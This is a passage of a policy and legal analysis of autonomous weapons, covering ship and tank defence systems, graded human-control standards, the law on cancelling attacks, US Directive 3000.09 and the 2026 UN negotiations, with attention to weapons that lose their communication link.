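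A weapon meant only to shoot down missiles can still endanger people. In February 1991 the Phalanx on the frigate USS Jarrett was in automatic mode when it fired at metal strips that the battleship USS Missouri had released as a decoy. Several rounds hit the Missouri, but nobody died. In December 2024 the crew of the cruiser USS Gettysburg mistook an American F/A-18 over the Red Sea for an anti-ship missile and shot it down, and both aviators ejected. Sauer's claim that such defences raise no humanitarian concern is true only when their targets are actually munitions.

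Sauer allows for one exception. If missiles and perhaps crewed aircraft attacked a frigate in overwhelming numbers, its crew might have to rely on autonomous fire to survive. He thinks people could afterwards judge the unintended danger to the pilots acceptable. The exception covers only desperate self-defence, so it would not allow a crew to leave the system on just because aircraft might appear.

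### Warships without crews

An uncrewed warship has as little time as a frigate to stop an incoming missile, but it has no sailors to protect. In 2025 the American research agency DARPA began sea trials of Defiant, a 55-metre experimental ship with no accommodation for people. By 2026 several navies were developing uncrewed vessels, some to carry missiles.

A supervisor on land would have the same 16 seconds to approve a shot at a fast missile, less the delay on the link. If the link is down, the ship must fire by itself or risk being sunk. The uncrewed boats that lost Starlink off California for nearly an hour would have been in this position if they had been armed and under attack.

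In the open sea, it seems reasonable to let an uncrewed ship defend itself against missiles without contact with its operators, because the danger to people is small. In a busy strait, a captain may accept a slight risk of hitting an airliner to save 200 sailors, but the same risk is much harder to justify for an empty ship. Sauer's exception for desperate self-defence doesn't apply, because there are no lives aboard to defend. An uncrewed ship may therefore need stricter limits than a crewed frigate sailing beside it, unless it is also protecting the frigate.

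American policy, by contrast, has expanded what supervised autonomous weapons may defend. The Pentagon's 2012 directive, quoted in Amoroso and Tamburrini's *The Ethical and Legal Implications of Autonomy in Weapons Systems*, allowed them to defend crewed bases and platforms against sudden or overwhelming attacks, provided that they did not select humans as targets. A 2023 revision added the defence of uncrewed vehicles and vessels against objects such as missiles. Supervising an uncrewed vessel still requires a link, so this permission is of limited use to one that has lost contact.

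Uncrewed vessels can also attack people. In May 2025 Ukraine's military intelligence service claimed that its Magura sea drones had used missiles to shoot down two Russian fighter jets over the Black Sea. The jets had crews, so under Sauer's reasoning a person should choose such targets even at sea, as with the tank gun.

### Tanks that already fire by themselves

Some tanks in cities already carry a weapon that fires without a human decision. This weapon, called an active protection system, detects an incoming rocket or missile and destroys it just before it hits the vehicle. The best-known example is Israel's Trophy, which the Israeli army used on its Merkava tanks in Gaza in 2014. The US Army has since fitted it to some of its Abrams tanks.

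These systems have far less time than the frigate. A rocket fired from 50 metres away at an average of 250 metres per second arrives in a fifth of a second, before most people could press a button. Boulanin and Verbruggen cite an estimate that a system that reacts in 300 milliseconds can stop a typical anti-tank missile only if the enemy launches it from at least 400 metres away. Such a system would often be useless in a street. A system that reacts in half a millisecond could stop a missile launched from within 10 metres.

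Boulanin and Verbruggen found 17 models, all designed to do everything from detection to firing without a person. A crew can switch the system off but can't veto a particular shot, so it controls the system almost entirely by deciding when to turn it on.

The target is a munition, as on the frigate, but people may be standing next to the tank. Many systems use explosive charges or a blast of pellets, which can injure civilians or friendly infantry. According to one account, which Boulanin and Verbruggen took from a meeting report, Trophy caused no civilian casualties in Gaza in 2014. That would be difficult to establish where many other weapons were killing people.

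Amoroso and Tamburrini would accept active protection in a supervised mode, except where there are many civilians. Those are also the places where enemies with rockets can get closest to a tank, so the crew may die if they turn the system off, but it may injure someone in the street if they leave it on. The army could keep its tanks out of crowded streets, give the crew other protection or choose a countermeasure that throws out fewer fragments. None of these options requires a person to approve each shot, which would be impossible.

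Trophy, a defence system that intercepts incoming rockets and missiles, reportedly shuts down on an uncrewed vehicle that loses contact with its operator. The shutdown puts only the vehicle at risk, and if the system stayed on, nobody could turn it off if civilians approached. A tank's crew can turn the system off themselves, so it need not shut down when the radio fails.

### Does the rule follow the target and the place?

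Trophy can also calculate where an attacker fired from. If an engineer connected that information to the main gun, the tank could destroy a rocket and then automatically shell the window it came from. The computer, the tank and the street would be the same for both shots, but the second would be aimed at a room that might contain a family as well as the attacker, so Sauer's standard would require a person to decide whether to fire it.

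The cases above support a rule based on the target and its surroundings more than on the vehicle that carries the weapon.

| | Few civilians nearby | Many civilians nearby |
|---|---|---|
| Incoming munition | A frigate's system may fire by itself for a short time. | Automatic fire needs tighter limits, or the crew may have to switch it off. |
| Vehicle or building with people inside, or people themselves | A person should normally choose or approve the target, though some would accept tight limits set before launch. | An informed person must decide on each shot. |

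The lower left cell is the most disputed. Someone who worries only about civilians might let a weapon search an empty desert for tanks. Sauer objects even if it kills only soldiers, because he believes that a machine which decides to kill reduces its victim to data, and that soldiers have human dignity too. By that argument, moving the tank gun from the city to the desert would reduce the danger of mistakes but would not make autonomous fire at people acceptable.

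Buyers of robotic sentry guns seem to have been cautious for a more practical reason. The South Korean manufacturer DODAAM designed its Super aEgis II to detect, warn and shoot people by itself. According to Boulanin and Verbruggen, prospective users worried about mistakes and asked for safeguards, so the company added a mode in which an operator must enter a password before the gun can fire. DODAAM said all its users had chosen this mode. This information is from 2017 and comes from the manufacturer, but it suggests that some armed forces wanted a person to decide whether to fire, even with a gun in a fixed position.

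Whether the vehicle has a crew still matters. A crew aboard can supervise the weapon and intervene without a radio link, and protecting their lives may justify risks that protecting an empty machine would not. But these differences don't make a civilian in the street any easier to recognise.

### Does the law require a trigger pull for every shell?

No treaty in force states that a person must trigger each shell, and an artillery officer can order a whole barrage with one decision. Armies have also used or developed weapons that leave more decisions to the machine. CNAS (2021), an American think tank, describes munitions that people send towards a group of targets, where they release smaller guided weapons that each select their own target. One missile was designed to carry six of these smaller weapons up to 190 miles to attack armoured vehicles. A tank commander could reasonably ask why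 a gun with AI should be under stricter control than such a missile.

Horowitz and Scharre likewise wanted a standard that fits weapons already in service. The United States has said at the UN talks that no fixed level of human judgement suits every context.

The objection is correct about present law, but Sauer is arguing for a new legal obligation. The demand that a person pull the trigger for each shell applies to a particular kind of gun in a city, so it would not automatically outlaw a barrage against an isolated column of tanks, let alone the frigate's defences. Even so, a government will not sign a treaty if it can't tell which of its weapons the rules would affect, so the rules must be more exact than "it depends on the context".

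### A graded standard

Amoroso and Tamburrini reject a single policy for all weapons. They argue that limits set before launch and supervision with a veto are each too weak for some weapons, while a ban on all autonomous targeting would also prohibit defences such as Phalanx, which they consider largely unproblematic.

Instead they adapt a scale by the computer scientist Noel Sharkey, which runs from the most human control to the least:

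1. A person selects the target and starts the attack.
2. Software suggests several targets, and a person chooses among them.
3. Software selects a target, and a person must approve it.
4. Software selects and engages, while a person supervises and can abort the attack.
5. Software selects and engages within limits that people set earlier, without further involvement.

The first two levels would be the default for every weapon. States could agree on exceptions, but each exception would have to preserve the three human roles of preventing disasters, answering for the attack and making the moral decision. A government that wanted more autonomy would therefore have to justify the exception, and could not simply point out that no rule forbids its weapon.

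Amoroso and Tamburrini's *What Makes Human Control Over Weapon Systems “Meaningful”?* sets out the exceptions as "if-then" rules. The "if" part covers what the weapon is for, where it operates and how it works, and the "then" part gives the level of human control required. A rule for the frigate might read, "If a weapon only defends a crewed ship against incoming missiles in the open sea, then supervision with a veto is enough." A drone that loiters, learns its targeting from data or coordinates with a swarm would need more human control because its behaviour is harder to predict.

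The tank gun in a city qualifies for none of Amoroso and Tamburrini's exceptions, because it is an offensive weapon, it attacks people and vehicles as they appear, and civilians are nearby. Software could suggest possible targets, but the gunner would have to choose among them. Having the gunner approve a single target picked by the software would not be enough, because Amoroso and Tamburrini fear that people would approve too readily. They are stricter than Sauer about what the software may propose, though he is more explicit that each shell needs its own decision.

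Where there is too little bandwidth for the first two levels, Amoroso and Tamburrini would allow the third for attacks on targets that people have planned in advance and for attacks in simple surroundings such as the high seas. A person could then at least check whether anything had changed. They make no such allowance for a gun that looks for new targets in a city, so a turret with too poor a link would not be allowed to fire.

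Active protection systems expose a weakness in the scale. Amoroso and Tamburrini place them at the fourth level, where a person can abort an attack, but nobody can abort one that takes a fraction of a second. If these systems are acceptable, it is because they attack munitions at very close range and the crew choose when to turn them on. It would be more honest to make an exception on those grounds than to rely on a veto nobody has time to use.

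Governments would also find it hard to agree on exceptions, because each would want one for its own weapons and the list would need revision as weapons changed. Enforcement is even harder, because an inspector can't tell from the outside of a turret how much its software does without a person. Amoroso and Tamburrini propose that states declare which weapons rely on an exception. They also mention a proposal by Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann for states to keep records of each engagement and release them when there is evidence of illegal autonomous fire. For a remotely operated turret, the record could include the picture on the gunner's screen at each shot and how old that picture was.

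## What do law and policy require once contact is lost?

The graded standards for the frigate and the tank gun are proposals. Existing international humanitarian law, which limits how armies may fight, applies to autonomous weapons, but countries have not agreed on a dedicated protocol for them, as Anews points out. Lawyers therefore have to use older, more general rules and governments' policies for their own forces to work out what an army owes civilians after a link is lost.

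### The duty to call off an attack

The most important of these rules is Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions. Anyone who plans or decides on an attack must first do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. They must also take all feasible precautions in choosing weapons and methods to avoid, or at least minimize, harm to civilians.

Under paragraph 2(b), the attackers must cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that

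- the target is not military,
- the target has special protection, as a hospital does, or
- the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage.

The last condition does not require an operator to abort whenever a civilian comes near. One person walking past an air defence radar may not make the attack excessive, but a full school bus stopping beside a single supply truck almost certainly would.

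The duty begins only when the problem "becomes apparent", so someone has to receive the information and be able to act on it. A failing link can prevent either. If only the video is lost and a soldier near the target reports the bus by radio, the operator knows about it and must send the abort command.

Russia, Ukraine, China, Britain and the Netherlands are parties to the protocol. The United States has signed but never ratified it, though it accepts that its forces must take feasible precautions.

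### Must attackers keep the ability to cancel?

On the narrower reading of paragraph 2(b), the duty binds only people who can still act. A gun crew can't recall a shell, so a crew that fired lawfully has not broken the rule if an ambulance drives into the impact area while the shell is in the air. Britain recorded this interpretation when it ratified the protocol in 1998, declaring that the duty extends only to those with "the authority and practical possibility to cancel or suspend the attack". On this reading, the operator of a drone that loses its link in the final dive would be in the same legal position as the gun crew.

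Under the wider reading, attackers must keep a means of cancelling or suspending an attack where this is feasible. Its supporters can point to the opening of Article 57, which requires constant care to spare civilians throughout military operations, and to the rule on choosing weapons. They can also argue that the duty to cancel would be worth very little if an army could escape it by buying drones without receivers. Customary law also binds states outside the protocol, and the ICRC's 2005 study of it formulated the rule as a duty to do "everything feasible" to cancel or suspend such an attack.

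Britain and several other states understand "feasible" as what is practically possible in the circumstances, including military considerations. So even the wider reading would not require an army to maintain a link through heavy jamming, or to transmit when the signal would reveal the crew's position to enemy artillery. Under that reading, though, an army would find it hard to justify switching off a working link over a town just to save the operator some effort.

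An unreliable link can still count as a feasible precaution. Suppose a commander can choose between two drones that hit equally often, one with a link and one without. In 10 of every 100 attacks, a civilian arrives during the final approach. The link works at that moment in 60% of cases, and the operator reacts in time in half of those. The drone with the link would spare civilians in

10 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 3 attacks out of 100

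The numbers are invented, but a commander could make this comparison. If both drones are available and cost about the same, the rule on choosing weapons favours the one with the link. If only the drone without a link is available and an enemy column is approaching, the commander may use it, provided the attack is otherwise lawful.

The narrower reading fits the words of paragraph 2(b) better, since nobody can be at fault for failing to do the impossible. But the duties that apply before launch already provide much of what supporters of the wider reading want. A commander who expects the link to fail can't count on correcting a mistake later, and so must decide before launch whether the attack would be lawful without any further check. That decision is often simple for a shell that lands within a minute or two at a point the gunners chose, but much harder for a drone that will search a district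 for several hours.

These duties belong to people, so software that makes a drone turn away from civilians would not take them over. The commander would still have to judge whether the software was reliable enough for the place and the target.

### Mines that must become harmless

Diplomats wrote a rule about lost control long before there were drones. During the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–05, both navies laid mines, and many of them drifted into shipping lanes. China told the 1907 peace conference in The Hague that such mines had killed hundreds of its citizens. Hague Convention VIII, adopted at that conference, restricts mines that explode on contact with a ship. Its first article forbids navies to use

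1. unanchored contact mines, unless they become harmless within an hour at most after the person who laid them ceases to control them,
2. anchored contact mines that do not become harmless as soon as they break loose, and
3. torpedoes that do not become harmless after missing their mark.

The drafters accepted that a navy would lose control of a floating mine and required it to limit the danger afterwards. A similar rule for drones could require the weapon to disarm itself a set time after the last valid message. The weapon would not need a working link to do this.

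An hour would be far too long for most drones. A mine drifting at 1 metre per second travels 3.6 km in an hour, while a drone at 100 km/h covers that distance in about 130 seconds. A limit of about two minutes would keep a drone roughly as close to the place where control ended as a one-hour limit keeps a mine. Most attacks with target lock could finish in that time, but the limit would stop a weapon that goes on searching for hours.

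The comparison is legally weak because the convention covers mines and torpedoes, and applies only if every country fighting in the war is a party. No court could convict a drone operator under it. The weapons also differ physically, since a disarmed mine floats or sinks, while a disarmed drone falls on whatever is below. A drone with target lock is following an object that a person chose, so a strict time limit would do less good for it than for a contact mine, which does not distinguish one ship from another.

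A later treaty, the 1996 amended mines protocol to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, applies the same idea to anti-personnel mines scattered from aircraft or by artillery. These mines must destroy themselves. No more than 10% may fail to do so within 30 days, and a backup must ensure that no more than 1 in 1,000 still works after 120 days. The protocol is a better precedent for drones because it sets failure rates that engineers can test, and because governments are discussing autonomous weapons under the same convention.

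### The American directive

The United States has one of the most detailed public policies, Directive 3000.09. The original version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), included a clause on lost links for semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms, such as the missiles on a remotely flown aircraft. Designers had to ensure that, "in the event of degraded or lost communications", such a weapon would not select and engage any target that an authorised operator had not already selected.

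The current public version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), omits that clause, which was the origin of the American rule mentioned earlier that a semi-autonomous weapon out of contact may not select a new target. The 2023 directive's definitions have much the same effect. They define a semi-autonomous weapon as one intended to engage only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. A drone designed to choose a new target when its link fails is therefore an autonomous weapon.

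The directive allows autonomous weapons, but three senior officials must approve most of them before formal development, and three must approve them again before the armed forces field them. Exceptions include supervised defences against incoming attacks, and the deputy secretary can waive the review for urgent military need.

| What the weapon does after losing its link | 2012 directive | 2023 directive |
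|---|---|---|
| Finishes an attack on a target the operator chose | Allowed | Allowed |
| Selects a new target, although it is classed as semi-autonomous | Designers must prevent this | Contradicts the definition of a semi-autonomous weapon |
| Selects targets as an approved autonomous weapon | Allowed within the approval | Allowed within the approval |

Human Rights Watch (2023) found that the revision did not radically change American policy and called it an inadequate response to the concerns about such weapons. The practical change for lost links may also be small, but the old clause was firmer because it required a particular design for loss of contact, whereas the new definition depends on what the weapon is intended to do. The difference matters because some weapons can operate fully autonomously and count as semi-autonomous only by doctrine and policy, according to Just Security's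 *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*. Commanders need approval to use such a weapon autonomously, but the directive no longer specifically addresses loss of the link.

Several general requirements still apply to a weapon that has lost contact. One is that if it can't complete an attack within the time, area and other limits that its commander and operator intended, it must end the attack or obtain further input from the operator. Without a link, it can only end the attack. But losing contact does not by itself trigger this requirement, so an approved weapon that is still inside its search area and time limit may continue.

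The Department of Defense also counts degraded communications and jamming as possible causes of "failure", and the armed services must design weapons to make failures less likely and less harmful. Under the directive, the aim is to reduce unintended attacks to an acceptable level, not to minimize risk by never attacking.

Its definition of a supervised autonomous weapon comes closest to requiring a link. Operators must be able to intervene and stop such a weapon before it does unacceptable damage, even if the weapon system fails. Since degraded communications can cause a failure, a weapon that operators can stop only over one easily jammed radio channel hardly fits the definition. A second channel would help, as would software that ceases fire when contact ends. But this affects only weapons that the armed forces want to classify as supervised, and a weapon that nobody can stop could go through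 the senior review instead.

### Weapons outside the directive

The directive covers crewed and uncrewed armed platforms, and guided munitions that can select targets automatically. It excludes cyber weapons, unarmed platforms, unguided munitions, mines, and munitions that an operator guides by hand, such as by laser or wire. A small attack drone that a pilot steers over fibre to impact would probably fall under the last exclusion. If the manufacturer added target lock, the drone would become a semi-autonomous weapon and the directive would apply.

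It is also unclear how far a person's choice of target extends once the target has moved. A "specific target group" can be a particular formation of enemy tanks, but not a model of tank in general. In an example from Just Security, a brigade sends a swarm of drones to attack a tank formation seen 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks have scattered by the time the drones arrive. It is uncertain whether the drones may search the area for individual tanks thought to have belonged to the formation.

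In 20 minutes, a tank driving at 30 km/h can travel 10 km. If it could have gone in any direction, it may be anywhere in an area of

π × 10² ≈ 314 square kilometres

With a link, the drones could send pictures to an operator, who would choose which vehicles to attack, but if the link is lost they must either abandon the attack or apply an order about one formation to any tank they find across an area the size of a large city. The second option looks much more like an attack on a general type of target, which only an autonomous weapon would be permitted to carry out.

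### Revisions in 2026

In June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered the defence secretary to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. That deadline passed in September, but no new version appears to be public, so outsiders can check only the 2023 text.

Other American guidance had already begun to change. In April the military approved a revised doctrine for choosing targets, according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, which draws on a Bloomberg report. According to the doctrine, systems will move from having a person initiate actions to having AI do so while people monitor it, and the speed of future war may require "completely autonomous systems". Asked about this, a Pentagon official said that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's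 AI does not select or strike targets by itself.

The official and the doctrine may both be right, because the official was describing present practice and the doctrine is about the future. But jamming can turn a monitored weapon into a completely autonomous one, and the updated directive will have to address that change.

### Positions on intervention after activation

Governments differ over whether a person must be able to stop a weapon after switching it on, and most have said little about what should happen when the link fails. Some of the statements summarised here are several years old.

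| Government or organisation | Must a person be able to intervene after activation? |
|---|---|
| ICRC | Yes, for the autonomous weapons it would not ban. Its 2021 position calls for effective supervision and for timely intervention and deactivation. |
| United States | Not in every case. Weapons must allow "appropriate levels of human judgment", which people may exercise before launch. |
| United Kingdom | Not in every case. In its 2022 policy, human involvement can mean supervision in real time or limits set beforehand. |
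| Russia | In principle, but the intervention may come from a higher-level control system, and each state should choose its own methods. |
| China | Its 2022 paper treats the impossibility of stopping a weapon as one mark of an unacceptable system. |
| Ukraine | It has published no clear general position. Its reported rules concern the human decision to attack more than the ability to stop an attack later. |
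| Netherlands | Not necessarily. The decision to deploy the weapon can be the point at which people exercise control. |

China's position would probably rule out very few weapons, although it sounds strict. Its 2022 paper lists five characteristics of an unacceptable weapon: it is lethal, no person is involved at any stage of its mission, nobody can terminate it, it kills indiscriminately, and it learns in ways that exceed human expectations. China seems to mean that a weapon is unacceptable only if it has all five. A drone that searches for targets without a link would therefore escape the ban if it did not learn during its mission, or if it could distinguish some targets from others. The same paper describes acceptable weapons as ones that people can suspend at any time. Taken literally, this would require a permanent link, but China has not explained what a weapon should do when its link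 is jammed.

Russia's position is even more permissive. In papers for the UN talks, Russia accepted that an operator or a higher-level control system should be able to change how a weapon works or switch it off. If a computer on another aircraft counts as a higher-level control system, a group of drones could meet this requirement without any contact with a person.

The ICRC asks for the most. Besides timely intervention, it would restrict the targets, area and duration of autonomous weapons, and allow them only where civilians are absent. These limits would reduce the danger if the link failed, though the ICRC does not offer them as a substitute for the link. In November 2026 it again urged states to ban unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that directly target people, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026).

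### The Dutch definition

In 2015 two bodies that advise the Dutch government on foreign affairs and international law defined an autonomous weapon as one that selects and engages targets matching criteria set in advance, after a person has decided to deploy it on the understanding that "an attack, once launched, cannot be stopped by human intervention". The government adopted the definition the following year.

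The advisers argued that people can exercise meaningful control over such a weapon in the wider process of an attack, when they set the criteria, study the surroundings and decide to launch. By this view, losing the link after launch does not reduce human control if the commander never planned to intervene, but it does if the commander approved the attack because an operator would be watching.

The Dutch and American definitions of an autonomous weapon cover different weapons. Phalanx, the ship's gun that fires at incoming missiles, meets the American definition because it can select and engage targets without further input, but it doesn't meet the Dutch one as long as its crew can stop it. A remotely supervised drone that can select targets would meet the American definition from the moment of activation, but it would meet the Dutch one only if the army had launched it knowing that nobody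 could stop it. If the drone lost contact unexpectedly, nobody could stop it either, but it would not clearly meet the Dutch definition.

This could become a loophole if a treaty used the Dutch wording. An army could call its drones stoppable because each has a receiver, even though it knows jamming usually blocks commands near the target. A better test would be whether operators can realistically stop the weapon in the conditions where the army intends to use it.

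The Dutch government has since supported banning weapons wholly outside human control and regulating others. It has also played a central part in the UN negotiations because a Dutch ambassador chaired the expert group.

### The UN text of 2026

The expert group worked from a draft that the chair kept revising. The December 2025 version, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), describes a lethal autonomous weapon as a combination of weapons and technological components that can identify, select and engage a target without intervention. This is closer to the American definition than to the Dutch one because it depends on what the weapon can do without a person, not on whether a person could stop it.

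At a consultation in January 2026, some participants complained that the draft no longer included the group's agreed language on predictability, traceability and reliability, Reaching Critical Will reported. Predictability is particularly important for a weapon out of contact because nobody can correct it if it does something unexpected. One delegation wanted a ban on systems that do not allow meaningful human control. During a session in March, the number of states willing to start negotiations based on the draft rose from over 40 to over 70, according to WILPF, a women's peace organisation.

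The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September, its chair told a United Nations preparatory meeting. The Dutch foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, announced that 128 countries had agreed on the text, according to The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). The governments did not decide whether the agreed elements would become binding law.

The most direct public evidence on intervention is Israel's objection, mentioned earlier, to language that seemed to require continuing control over a weapon's operation. Israel's view does not bind other delegations, but the group adopted its report by consensus, and Israel is very unlikely to have accepted a general duty to keep every weapon connected and ready for deactivation.

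### The Review Conference of November 2026

The convention's Seventh Review Conference met in Geneva from 16 November until the early hours of 21 November. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed formal negotiations on a binding instrument. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reported that about 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon, but that the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the approach. LB.ua, citing The Guardian, reported that Russia had dragged out the proceedings and that Ukraine was among the countries that supported a protocol or would accept one.

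The conference gave the expert group two more years to develop an instrument, and the group may also recommend its legal form, including a binding protocol. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said the path to a binding instrument was still open, Anews reported. The ICRC regretted that governments had missed the chance to start treaty negotiations at once. It reminded them that 163 states had supported a call for negotiations in a UN General Assembly committee in October.

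That majority can't force a result in Geneva, because the convention's members decide by consensus. A single government can block a protocol in 2028, as it could in 2026. Countries that want binding rules could negotiate elsewhere, as they did for the treaty banning anti-personnel mines, but the countries most likely to use autonomous weapons might not join.

### Does any binding rule demand a continuous link?

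No binding international rule today requires a continuous link to an armed drone or robot. Such a rule would outlaw many ordinary weapons, including shells, most torpedoes and missiles that home in on a target after launch.

An attack can still be unlawful because there is no link. Article 51 of Additional Protocol I prohibits indiscriminate attacks, including those with weapons that an army cannot direct at a specific military objective or whose effects it cannot limit as the law requires. Suppose a commander sends a drone to attack pickup trucks in a busy town, and its software cannot tell soldiers' trucks from builders' trucks. An operator with a good link could examine each truck before an attack, but without a link the attack would probably be indiscriminate from the moment of launch. The lack of a link might make no legal difference if the target were a warship alone in the open sea.

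The commander must also consider how likely the link is to fail. If a unit's recordings show that it loses contact in four out of ten final approaches, its planners can't rely on the operator's ability to abort as a safeguard. Jamming might excuse an operator who tried to call off a strike and could not, but it would not excuse a commander who approved a search of a crowded street while expecting the link to fail.

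Proving any of this after an attack is difficult. In 2021 UN experts reported that Turkish-made Kargu-2 drones in Libya had attacked retreating forces without a data connection to their operators. Some analysts concluded that the drones had selected their own targets, but Just Security notes that the manufacturer, STM, disputes this. The missing connection does not establish who chose the targets, because a drone with target lock can also finish an attack without a connection after an operator has chosen the target.

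An army can set stricter rules for itself than treaties require. A commander's rules of engagement may forbid a crew to fire without live video, or require a drone to turn back whenever its link fails. A soldier who disobeys can be punished even though no treaty contains the rule. Armed forces usually keep such rules secret and can change them at short notice, so civilians near a target cannot know whether the drone above them must break off an attack when it loses contact.
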